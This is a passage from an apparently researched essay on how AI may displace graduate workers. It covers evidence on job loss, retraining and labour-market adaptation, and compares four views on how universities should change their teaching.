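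Fan then simulates AI reaching the same scale by 2030. Employment absorbs less than a third of the shift at first and another third over the following two decades, and workers recover only about a third of their wage losses. Fan assumes both the size and the date of the shock, so the simulation is not a forecast. He also compares exposed occupations only with less exposed ones, which leaves out any general rise in pay. He finds that cognitive skills transfer between occupations better than manual skills do, which favours graduates.

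### How new cohorts replace old ones

A labour market can also adjust without anyone changing occupation, if young people choose different work from the people who are retiring. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, compared American men's jobs after two waves of technology. When electricity and assembly lines raised demand for factory occupations after 1900, older and younger men moved into them to a similar extent, and employment there grew quickly. When computers raised demand for other occupations after 1980, relative pay in them rose within a decade, but relative employment grew only after 2000, almost entirely because of younger workers.

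Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the skills needed for the new jobs were to those needed for existing ones. Factory jobs in 1900 needed much the same skills as other jobs, but computer-intensive jobs in 1980 needed different ones, so workers over 30 mostly stayed where they were and the economy adjusted as new workers entered. In all 17 rich countries they examined, recent growth in these occupations was stronger among younger workers.

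Competition from Chinese imports after 2000 had a similar effect. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed American workers from 2000 to 2019 and found that after 2010 the affected areas more than made up for the jobs they had lost, while the affected workers on average did not recover. The new jobs went almost entirely to young adults and immigrants taking their first job in the US, and many were in low-paid services. The losses fell hardest on factory workers without degrees, so the findings may overstate what displaced graduates would suffer. They still show that healthy regional employment figures can hide lasting damage to the people who lost their jobs.

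Universities train many of the new entrants to the workforce, so better curricula can do far more in a slow transition than in a fast one. If a career lasts 40 years, entrants replace about 2.5% of the workforce a year. In Levy Yeyati's model, 28% of the workforce loses its work between 10% and 90% adoption. If that takes 14.6 years, entrants would replace about 37% of the workforce, so in principle new graduates with different skills could do much of the adjusting. If it takes 4.4 years, they would replace 11%. A student who began a four-year degree at the start of the fast transition would graduate near its end, even if the university had already changed its courses, which also takes time.

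Some occupations already seem to be adjusting to AI as fewer young people enter them. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that the number of workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8% for every 12-point rise in its AI exposure score (out of 100). Most of the fall was in office support, particularly customer service. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, which suggests that fewer were entering, not that firms were laying them off. This is healthy if those who would have entered found good jobs elsewhere, but the fall in entry alone cannot show that they did.

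### How much displaced workers lose, and for how long

The speed of automation matters more because many people in the US who lose their jobs do not soon earn as much as before. In *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports on research by Goldman Sachs economists who followed more than 20,000 people. In the ten years after workers lost a job to technology, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of people who had lost jobs for other reasons.

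Most of the damage from losing a job seems to come from taking worse-paid work. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury) finds that people who lost jobs in the Great Recession of 2007–09 earned less mainly because their hourly pay fell and recovered slowly, if at all. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) attributes 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New vacancies in a worker's old occupation require skills the worker lacks, so the worker moves to an occupation that still uses the old skills but pays less.

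The Bureau of Labor Statistics looked at people who had lost full-time jobs they had held for at least three years and were back in full-time work. In January 2026, about 49% of them earned at least as much as they had in the lost job, down from 62% two years earlier.

Goldman's economists also found that losing a job to technology does more harm in a recession. Workers displaced by technology are then unemployed for about three weeks longer than other displaced workers, and their risk of leaving the labour force is five percentage points higher. This is some of the best evidence that displaced workers do worse when many people lose jobs at once. It does not cleanly test Levy Yeyati's queue, because firms also create fewer jobs in a recession.

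Young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as other workers displaced by technology, because they switched occupations more readily and moved into more analytical work. Graduates may find this harder now that AI does analytical work too. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, are fairly optimistic about most exposed workers. Of the 37.1 million in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations whose workers are better equipped than average to change jobs. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative work, are highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. These estimates are based on workers' own characteristics, however, and savings or transferable skills help less when millions of similar people are also looking for work.

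### How well mid-career retraining works

The main American retraining programme operates under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which pays for job-search help and training. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) analysed 23 million participation records, mostly from 2017 to 2023. Only about 5% of participants received any training. After the programme, 45% of participants returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation, and few moved into less routine work. Apprenticeships had the best results, and success declined with age.

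Even these results are probably too favourable, because the researchers could score only people who had found work again. Many participants also started from unusually low pay, which tends to recover without help. Jacobs and Canedy note that earlier randomised trials of US programmes found no statistically significant improvement in employment or earnings. But they tracked workers for only a year after the programme, and the benefits of training may take longer to appear. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) found signs that the benefits of publicly funded training might still be growing when its data ended.

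Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, found more encouraging results for the same programme. They used data on 1.9 million periods of training to compare trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. For workers from highly AI-exposed occupations, training added about $1,000 a quarter to earnings before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–24. Most of the improvement came from moves into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part came from courses that taught skills useful alongside AI.

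The two studies are compatible, because training can help the people who get it even though most participants get none. But Hyman and colleagues did not assign training at random, so part of the $3,000 may reflect the motivation of people who chose to train. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common occupations among the exposed trainees included customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. Success in retraining people from such jobs is weak evidence of what a displaced lawyer or programmer could expect.

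Scale is also a problem. WIOA gives about 200,000 people a year training vouchers, at a total cost of $500 million, according to Jacobs and Canedy. If several million people a year trained for the same less exposed occupations, they would compete for the same vacancies, and the return on training would probably fall.

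## The case that workers and labour markets will adapt

Many economists and some computer scientists expect AI to change most cognitive jobs without making large numbers of graduates unemployable. They argue that people will find new things to do, that cheaper services will attract more customers, that most jobs include work AI cannot easily take over, and that firms reorganise slowly. These arguments are largely independent, so if one is wrong, the others can still hold.

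The best-known version is the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades. They do not predict that AI will stop improving. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) limits the claim to the period before any "future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself.

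### New tasks and the telephone operators

About 60% of jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). This is the reinstatement effect on a large scale, but it took 78 years, and the figure does not show whether displaced workers got any of the new jobs. The automation of American telephone exchanges is more informative because cities automated at different times, so economists can compare them.

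In 1920 telephone operators, mostly young women, connected calls by plugging wires into switchboards. By 1940 AT&T, then the largest US employer, had replaced most local operators with dial equipment in more than half of its network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) found that when a city switched to dial, the number of women aged 16–25 working as operators immediately fell by 50–80%. The study covers white, American-born women, who held almost all of these jobs. The change removed about 2% of young women's jobs. Because turnover was high, it may have closed off a first job to as many as 10–15% of the largest cohorts.

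Yet women who came of age after the switch were as likely to work as those who came of age before it. More of them became typists, secretaries and food service workers, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that wages fell significantly. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who had become available.

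The women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working than similar operators in cities that had not switched. Operators who still worked had moved, on average, to occupations that paid about 5% less. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 18 were back at the telephone company after a year and 33 had jobs in other industries. The local recovery was also weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when employers had less use for the women the exchanges no longer needed.

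### Whether people would do the new tasks

Dial equipment could not type letters, so it did not compete for secretarial jobs. But AI that can write a firm's reports may also be able to do whatever new tasks the firm invents once reports take less work to produce. Feigenbaum and Gross still think their findings apply widely, partly because operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers at risk today probably will. They acknowledge that telephone automation directly affected a smaller share of employment than AI might.

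Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's new tasks to consist increasingly of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They compare this to factories, where people now monitor production lines and program robots instead of doing most of the manual work. This is a plausible description of future jobs, but we can infer little from it about how many there will be. If one person can supervise AI doing the work of twenty, demand for that work has to grow twentyfold to keep all twenty employed.

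Freelance work offers some early evidence. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT use with job postings on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for postings that involved AI than for other postings in the same category and month. Video production, marketing automation and connecting AI to existing software each made up a larger share of this AI-related work in 2025 than in 2023. Over roughly the same period, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall.

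AI is therefore creating paid tasks as well as removing them. The study does not show whether the new tasks make up for the lost ones, or whether the writers got them. Its authors work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if people believe that AI creates work.

### Cheaper services and growing demand

The contract reviewers described earlier gained jobs when clients responded strongly to lower prices. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, think demand for software responds in the same way. The number of American programmers has grown from almost none around 1950 to millions, even as better tools made each one far more productive. In farming, jobs fell as productivity rose, because people can eat only so much.

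Graduate occupations probably differ in the same way. Narayanan points out that AI makes it easier to file lawsuits, which creates work for lawyers. But a company needs only one annual audit, however cheap audits become.

Even for software, the evidence is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that is right, AI has so far eliminated more jobs in the occupation than cheaper software has added. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the data leave out self-employed engineers. More recently, SIEPR reports that job postings for software developers grew faster than other postings over the year to mid-2026.

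The evidence on translators is harder to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but in July 2026 Narayanan said their employment had stayed more or less stable. Stable employment does not rule out lower rates of pay.

### Why AI does not simply take jobs apart

Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks", so the effect of AI depends on how much it costs to separate a task from the rest of the job. They object to exposure scores, which treat a job as a list of tasks that AI can take over one by one. Notes from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance on a talk by Garicano give several reasons why separating tasks can be expensive: some need close coordination, some provide knowledge that helps with others, and sometimes an employer can judge only the combined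 result. Radiologists, for example, read scans, but they also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. Hospitals are hiring them in record numbers, even though the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace them.

Automating some tasks can also make the remaining ones more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole job. Suppose a lawyer spends 10 hours on each of four tasks on a case, and doubling the time spent on a task improves its quality by a fifth. If AI takes over two of the tasks and does them as well as she did, she can spend 20 hours on each of the other two, which raises the quality of the work on the case by 44% (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

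Her firm could instead give her two cases and keep the quality the same. Whether it then needs fewer lawyers again depends on demand, so this argument partly relies on the previous one.

Workers who keep their jobs can also gain or lose. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, find that changes in the tasks that jobs contain are enough to have large effects on earnings, and that these effects vary widely between workers. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of an accounting clerk who stops doing routine bookkeeping and is left with unusual cases and clients. Fewer people can do that job, so wages may rise while employment falls. If AI does the hardest part of a job instead, more people can do the rest, so wages may fall while employment rises.

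A strong bundle of tasks may protect only the senior worker. In Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, the most expert job can survive while the less expert job that used to include the automated task disappears. That would hurt new graduates, who tend to start in the less expert jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for bundling comes from software. They divide an engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing and taking responsibility for the result. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as much code but only 30% more software releases. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of the job, so if AI did that third eight times faster, engineers would produce about 41% more. Even instant coding would raise output by only 50%.

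These limits hold only while people do the two thirds of the work that isn't coding. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will keep doing it, because teams have to decide what they want and answer for what they release. Someone does have to be accountable, but that may not take many people, and much of testing is cognitive work that AI can learn to do. If AI made coding instant and halved the time the rest takes, each engineer would produce three times as much as before.

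### Why firms reorganise slowly

Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first generating station. At first, owners only replaced their steam engines with electric ones. The large gains came after they redesigned factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to need similar changes, and Narayanan says this reorganisation has not really begun even in software engineering.

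AT&T was slow to automate for similar reasons. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but the company began adopting it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute much of the delay to how closely call switching was connected to nearly everything else AT&T did. Adoption that is slow across a country can still displace workers suddenly. Once a city switched, its operators lost their jobs almost at once.

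Firms also have reasons not to trust AI. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that is 70% accurate might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A firm can automate the tasks that the first agent always gets right, but someone has to check everything the second one does. Mistakes such as deleting customer data can make the firm legally liable. Much of what employees know about their firm is tacit, so AI cannot learn it from documents.

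AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because firms do not have to build new factories to use it and it can help them redesign their procedures. *AI is not normal technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI may not continue to resemble earlier technologies. History is a better guide to how long firms take to reorganise around a new tool than to what would happen if AI could eventually reorganise firms itself.

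### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of AI use in the US vary widely, mainly because surveys count different things.

| Measure in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Business establishments that use AI, from the Census Bureau | 25.0% |
| Employed people who use AI at work, from a household survey | Over 40% |
| Customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, that pay for AI | Over 50% |
| Employees who use AI at work, according to executives | Over 80% |

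The first figure comes from *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and the others from SIEPR. The Census figure is low partly because it gives small businesses the same weight as large employers, while Ramp's customers are more likely than most firms to be in technology. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI.

Americans have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers. About 40% of adults used it within two years of the first mass-market product, while only 20% used a PC within three years. This weakens the claim that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that PCs were expensive, and that most people used AI so little in August 2024 that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. But that estimate is more than two years old, and the Census figure for AI adoption by firms has since been 2.3 percentage points higher than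 firms had predicted six months earlier.

SIEPR reports that firms typically use AI in only one or two business functions, or more widely but infrequently. Firms started using AI quickly, so the case for slow change now depends on them taking a long time to reorganise.

### Unemployment and announced layoffs

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's report on the official figures. But payrolls fell by 6,000, when forecasters had expected them to rise by 90,000. In the Census data that SIEPR reviewed, only 5% of firms reported any effect of AI on employment, and as many reported gains as losses. A large Danish study found that AI had changed workers' tasks but not their employment, hours or earnings.

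These figures are reassuring about the present, but they are weak evidence about the future. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that the effects of earlier technologies took years or decades to appear in economic data. People who argue that reorganisation will be slow should expect the same delay with AI, so they cannot treat a few calm years as strong evidence that its eventual effects will be small.

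Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 59,000 a year. By comparison, roughly 2.5 million Americans a year lost jobs in 2023–25 because their employer closed, moved, cut their position or had too little work. In June 2026 Goldman separately estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice the average rate of announced AI layoffs. Slower hiring, which layoff counts miss, could explain much of the difference.

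The reasons employers give for job cuts are a poor guide to AI's effect on employment. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, recorded 38,579 planned cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, although AI had not become worse at replacing people. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble. When the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, its founder, Jack Dorsey, cited AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure.

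Some firms also cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. In a Harvard Business Review survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% reported large cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% reported large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Workers laid off in anticipation of AI have lost their jobs even if it never works as planned. Other firms cut staff to free up money for AI investments.

Official filings, by contrast, may understate AI's role in layoffs. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers to tick a box on mass-layoff notices if AI played a part. By late May 2026, one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Firms may be more reluctant to cite AI on a government form than in a message to investors.

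The autumn evidence is less encouraging. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman considers the wave of AI layoffs delayed and expects another year in which firms do little hiring or firing. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, quoted Goldman's analyst Sarah Dong as writing that AI's effect on the labour market had become "increasingly visible in recent months". In an October memo, the bank said the effect had spread from technology to finance, telecoms and administrative services. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that workers who lose AI-exposed jobs are taking about five weeks longer to find new ones, and that those aged 35 and over are doing worst.

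### What would count against this view

If unemployment rose faster in highly exposed occupations than in others, that would be evidence against the adaptive view, especially if it continued while the rest of the economy grew. So would falling pay among displaced graduates who find new work. The argument from new tasks would fail if firms kept inventing tasks but gave most of them to AI from the start.

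Software engineering is the best place to test the bundling and demand arguments first, because AI is most advanced there and Narayanan and Kapoor have clearly predicted that demand for engineers will hold steady or grow. If software releases began to rise as fast as the amount of code while firms employed fewer engineers, both arguments would have failed in the field where their supporters consider them strongest.

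## Four views of what universities should do

Universities have to choose what to teach before anyone knows which forecasts about AI and work are right. A student who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2031, after the latest date in Amodei's original warning. Some people want universities to teach the use of AI in every subject, some want them to protect general education, and some want them to move teaching towards work that AI does badly. Others expect changing the curriculum to help little, because they think graduates' main problems have other causes.

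Many people hold more than one of these views, and nearly everyone wants graduates with good judgement. They disagree about how students acquire it and whether employers will keep paying for it.

### Teach AI use in every discipline

Kelechi Ekuma, of the University of Manchester's Global Development Institute, argues that existing courses should each cover how AI is changing their subject (*Artificial intelligence, automation, and the future of development studies*, *Frontiers in Education*, 2026). A governance course would examine how public bodies use algorithms to make decisions and who answers for the results. A research methods course would have students use AI to map literature and code evidence, with an emphasis on verifying its output. Students might defend written work orally or submit a record of how they researched it.

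Ekuma's article concerns one field and aims for more than skill with AI tools. It lists five capacities that students should build over a whole degree: understanding where AI fails, judging whether its advice suits a particular place, weighing ethical consequences, working with others, and continuing to learn. *Universities must rethink how they prepare students for an AI-powered world* (Stafford, 2026) quotes Ekuma as saying that the skills likely to matter most are "those that AI struggles to replicate".

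The economist Tyler Cowen puts more weight on practice, proposing that students spend a third of their time learning to use AI. Marginal Revolution's *Tyler Cowen's AI campus* (2026) reports his view that this would not come at the expense of other subjects. He made a similar case in a podcast interview that the Hoover Institution (2026) posted. Van Oostrom (2026), in *AI literacy is everyone's responsibility*, calls AI education a foundational requirement for every graduate. San Francisco Bay University has already put AI assignments into every general education class, according to eCampus News' *Higher education's AI denial is not academic integrity, it's institutional negligence* (2026).

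The best argument for teaching AI within disciplines is that checking AI's work requires knowledge of the subject. A general course can warn students that chatbots invent legal cases, but it takes a law student to notice that a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) applies this to the skills that look most threatened, recommending that universities keep teaching writing, coding and the synthesis of information, with more emphasis on evaluating and correcting what AI produces. The study does not identify the causal effect of LLMs on jobs, so its recommendation is reasonable but untested.

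Direct evidence that AI skills help graduates is weak. In the survey behind *Artificial intelligence skills and their impact on the employability of university graduates*, people who reported knowing more about AI also reported better job opportunities. But the survey recorded graduates' own perceptions, and ambitious graduates may be more likely both to learn AI and to find good jobs.

This view depends most on the premise that employers will keep paying people to work with AI. If AI soon does whole tasks reliably, nobody will need a graduate to direct it. What students learn also has to stay useful until they graduate. One supporter of Cowen's proposal admits in the same Marginal Revolution post that "for now, it is very hard to keep up". Clewley and Clewley (2025), in *Building connections with AI industry is vital to keeping degrees relevant*, would let lecturers change a course while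 it is running. They also say that graduates need to be able to think critically and keep learning, which concedes much to people who would rather protect general education.

A more damaging objection is that using AI in coursework may prevent students from learning enough to use it well. The Atlantic's *Colleges Are Preparing to Self-Lobotomize*, by a teacher at Ohio State University, responds to the university's plan to embed AI education in every undergraduate curriculum. It argues that using AI erodes the skills students will need in an age of automation. Cowen and his critics could both be partly right if AI helps students who already know a subject but harms beginners. Universities would then need to decide whether to introduce it and at what point in a degree.

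### Protect general education

In *Reshaping universities to suit the untested AI economy is wrong* (Times Higher Education, August 2026), the philosophers Belic and Maheshwari start from the purpose of a degree. They argue that students will be citizens and voters as well as employees, and that the value of independent thought never depended on what it pays. EDUCAUSE Review's *The University, the Chatbot, and a Call for a New Mission* (2026) similarly calls for universities to put human development, including ethical reasoning and mental health, ahead of transmitting knowledge.

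Belic and Maheshwari also argue that an overhaul makes little sense even as preparation for work. Nobody knows which AI skills employers will reward in five years, and a tool that helps workers now may later replace them. If "AI skills" means judging what AI produces, they argue, students first need knowledge and reasoning of their own, which universities already teach. If it means proficiency with particular tools, employers know their needs better than universities do and can provide the training. Putting that training into degrees would shift its cost from companies to students and the public.

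They think university students should experiment with AI and learn how companies train these systems, why those systems fail, and how they affect privacy and working conditions. They think a dedicated course would be enough for at least some disciplines.

The choice between general reasoning and tool training leaves out knowledge of how well AI does the tasks in a particular field. An experienced auditor who uses AI, for example, learns which parts of an audit it handles well and which it gets wrong. That knowledge is specific to auditing, but much of it could survive a change of software. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* recommends teaching this kind of skill. Firms could teach it too, though a firm that has stopped hiring beginners has little reason to.

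A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) reaches a similar conclusion solely because no one knows which specific skills will be in demand. It recommends a return to fundamentals: mathematics, logic, careful reading, clear writing and the evaluation of evidence. It says these "would age far better than narrow technical competencies".

As preparation for work, general education also depends on a forecast that broad reasoning skills will keep earning a wage, and on students actually acquiring them. LLMs already read, write and summarise evidence, so if nobody can predict which skills will keep their value, nobody can be sure that these will. The forecast is still more plausible than one about skill with a particular piece of software, since people have long used reasoning skills in many occupations.

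In *The Questions Are Big*, Burke calls "critical thinking" a "very bad hill to die on" as a definition of what universities teach, because the term is either almost empty or too narrow for what people want it to promise. He adds that universities claim to develop the highest forms of thinking from the first day, but that most students reach them only near the end of a four-year degree, if at all.

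The civic argument avoids all these problems because it would hold even if AI did every job. For the same reason, a student cannot use it to judge whether a degree will lead to paid work.

### Move teaching towards what AI does badly

*The Great Unlearning* (2025), an essay from the business school accreditor AACSB, argues that teaching an algorithmic style of thinking prepares students "for a competition they’ve already lost". The essay counts expertise in a subject and the ability to verify claims among the skills needed to use AI well, so it does not argue for dropping academic knowledge.

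*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) proposes moving classroom hours to cases that involve negotiation, regulatory judgement, physical presence and crisis response. It would treat skill with AI as a basic requirement, as spreadsheet skills were for finance graduates in 1995. Finance students would still build valuation models, but they would also practise checking models built by AI agents for invented revenue assumptions.

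The same paper uses exposure scores to decide which programmes should change first. Programmes leading to financial, legal and administrative occupations, with projected 2030 scores of at least 0.40, should change immediately. Those leading to healthcare support, at about 0.32 to 0.35, can wait longer. These are small differences to base a timetable on, since exposure scores have proved unstable.

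The economist Jacob Light, in Education Next's *Higher Ed Has Withstood Past Innovative Shocks*, says LLMs seem quite capable of the data analysis, modelling and policy evaluation that economics students learn. He nevertheless does not see high scores on his exposure measure as a warning against studying economics or computer science. He thinks the measure matters particularly for how universities check whether students are still developing those skills.

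This view assumes that someone can identify, several years ahead, which kinds of work AI will still do badly. But Daniel Susskind, an economist at Gresham College in London, argues in *Education* (2026) that we do not know enough about the future to pick out "future-proof" skills and teach them. He would change what, how and when universities and schools teach to prepare people for that uncertainty. According to the publisher's summary, his *What Should My Children Do?* recommends teaching and testing students both with and without AI.

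### Why schools might teach the skills AI replaces

Universities could instead drift towards teaching the skills that AI devalues. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, describes how this could happen even if every school tries to help its students. For example, AI tutors may make programming easier to teach, so schools teach more of it, while AI coding tools lower programmers' pay.

In the model, a school divides a student's time between a routine cognitive skill, such as data entry or coding, and a skill such as negotiation. If *t* is the time spent on the routine skill and *T* is the total, the school chooses *t* to maximise

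*p* × *A*(*t*) + *q* × *B*(*T* − *t*)

Here *A* and *B* are the amounts of the two skills that the student learns, and *p* and *q* are what a unit of each skill pays. AI in the classroom raises the return to time spent on the routine skill more than the return to time spent on the other. AI in the workplace lowers *p* but not *q*. Peterson compares a "naive" school, which keeps using the pay rates from before AI spread, with an "informed" planner, who uses the rates graduates will face.

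A simple example shows how the two differ. Suppose routine skill and negotiation pay the same at first, and students learn each in proportion to the square root of the time they spend on it, so the first hours teach the most. Students then do best by dividing their time equally. Now suppose AI helps students learn 50% more routine skill in the same time, but doesn't change how negotiation is taught or what it pays. The table shows earnings relative to those before AI.

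| Pay for the routine skill | Share of time the naive school gives it | Share that maximises earnings | Earnings, naive school | Earnings, informed planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 69% | 69% | +27.5% | +27.5% |
| Down 20% | 69% | 59% | +9.8% | +10.5% |
| Down 50% | 69% | 36% | −16.7% | −11.6% |

The naive school makes the same choice in every row because it ignores the new pay. Peterson proves that the gap between its choice and the informed planner's keeps growing as AI spreads, provided that the fall in pay always outweighs the improvement in teaching. He assumes this condition rather than deriving it. It fails in the middle row, where even the informed planner raises the time spent on the routine skill from 50% to 59%. Here the naive school is right to teach more of the routine skill than before, though it still teaches too much.

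In this example, the mistake also costs graduates fairly little. When pay for the routine skill halves, perfect foresight would save them about five percentage points of earnings, but they would still be 11.6% worse off than before AI. The cost could be higher in practice because Peterson takes pay as given, whereas if schools all trained more people in the same skill, its pay would fall further. But university students partly choose their own subjects, so they can avoid some of a planner's mistakes.

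Peterson extends the model to persistence and other qualities that schools do not reward. He assumes that students develop them by struggling with hard work and that classroom AI removes some of the struggle. A school that ignores this buys more AI than is good for its students, even if it forecasts pay correctly.

In another extension, AI devalues intermediate skill but leaves basic skill and expertise more valuable. Someone who knows a little programming can direct AI, and an expert can supervise complex systems, but someone in between competes with AI directly. An informed planner would then teach students either the basics or enough to become experts. Future experts still have to pass through the intermediate level, so the advice is to avoid ending a student's training there. A university that followed it might offer a short coding course to most students and a demanding one to a few.

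### What ratings from 20 educators can support

The model holds only if the skills that AI makes easier to teach are the same ones whose pay it will lower. To see whether this was plausible, Peterson recruited a convenience sample of 20 educators and gave each of them eight skills at random from a list of 194. They rated how AI would change the efficiency of teaching each skill, on a five-point scale from a loss of 30% or more to a gain of 30% or more. They produced 152 ratings of 90 skills, fewer than two per skill on average.

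For the workplace side, he had six LLMs compare the skills in pairs and combined their judgements into a ranking. The rank correlation between the educators' ratings and this ranking was 0.377, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.251 to 0.486. If we ignore ties, this means the two rankings put about 69% of pairs of skills in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

The result held up in several statistical checks, but the larger problem is that the ranking combines effects that help workers with effects that displace them. The LLMs were asked which skill AI would affect more and told to count both kinds of effect. A skill could therefore rank high because AI will make people who have it more productive and better paid, so the correlation does not show that AI will lower pay for the skills it helps to teach.

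Educators and LLMs may also share the belief that AI is good at procedures with checkable answers. When Peterson controlled for whether a skill involved such procedures, the association weakened by nearly 40%. Across all 194 skills, the correlation was 0.295, but he had to fill in 104 missing ratings with the help of an LLM's estimates. On average, the educators expected AI to make almost no difference to teaching efficiency, though their ratings varied widely between skills. Peterson calls the evidence "suggestive" and uses it only to motivate the model.

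### Whether universities look ahead

The survey did not ask educators whether they consider future pay, and there seems to be no systematic test of whether universities do. Peterson thinks they don't, because institutions are held accountable for immediate, measurable results such as test scores. This is plausible for schools, but universities also face pressure from applicants who want jobs.

Few universities can be as uninformed as the naive school, which never learns that pay has changed. A university that relied on four-year-old salary figures would do better. If pay for a skill fell by 2% a year, true pay would be about 8% below the university's figure. If it fell by 10% a year, the gap would be about 34%. The drift that Peterson describes is therefore much more dangerous when AI changes pay quickly.

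Some anecdotal evidence suggests that university leaders are thinking ahead about AI. In *Universities would prefer not to*, Robbins describes a provost who knows AI well and wants to change her institution, but is too busy fighting to keep it running amid changes in federal science funding. Ohio State's plan anticipates a workplace where every graduate uses AI, although that prediction may be wrong.

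Peterson suggests publishing pay forecasts as a range of scenarios and asking accreditors to check that programmes develop skills such as resilience and complex communication. *Deskilling the Knowledge Economy*, from NASBE, the association of US state boards of education, also recommends better forecasting of skills, but for schools. Forecasts would help a university that doesn't look ahead but would do little for that provost. Peterson proposes a way to find out how common each problem is. If he is right, institutions with weak ties to industry will probably spend more and more teaching time on skills for which forecasters expect demand to fall.

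### Expect little from curricula

If 100 graduates compete for 80 suitable jobs, a better course may change which 80 get them, but 20 still go without. This is the best argument for expecting little from curricula. Any one university can improve its graduates' chances and report a success while graduates as a whole gain nothing. The argument holds only if the number of openings is roughly fixed. If firms expand or hire more people because graduates are better prepared, curricula can also raise employment.

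Susskind thinks education's usefulness depends on the kind of technological unemployment. In the "frictional" kind, jobs exist but displaced workers cannot take them. He thinks this kind is more likely for now and in the medium term, and that more education remains the best response to it. In the "structural" kind, there is not enough work for everyone, and he considers education ineffective against it. Susskind (2026), in *A World Without Work*, takes structural unemployment seriously partly because the leaders of large technology companies hope to build AGI within a decade.

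Susskind's *Work, Out of Reach* (2026) describes three obstacles that can keep people out of work even when jobs exist: lacking the skills, living in the wrong place, and having an identity at odds with the work. A course in patient care will not help a graduate who cannot afford to move to where hospitals are hiring, or who does not want to be a carer.

Others think the problem lies in first jobs. Gap Letter's *AI Is About To Make Us Redesign Education Around Work* argues that learning is usually not the same as doing, and that education should be built around work. It cites an estimate from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that the average full-time college student spends only about 25 hours a week learning. On this view, a new syllabus achieves little unless students also gain experience that employers recognise.

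A third reason to expect little from new course content is that degrees may mostly signal ability, as the economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Case Against Education* (2018). If so, what courses teach would matter less than whether employers can still trust grades.

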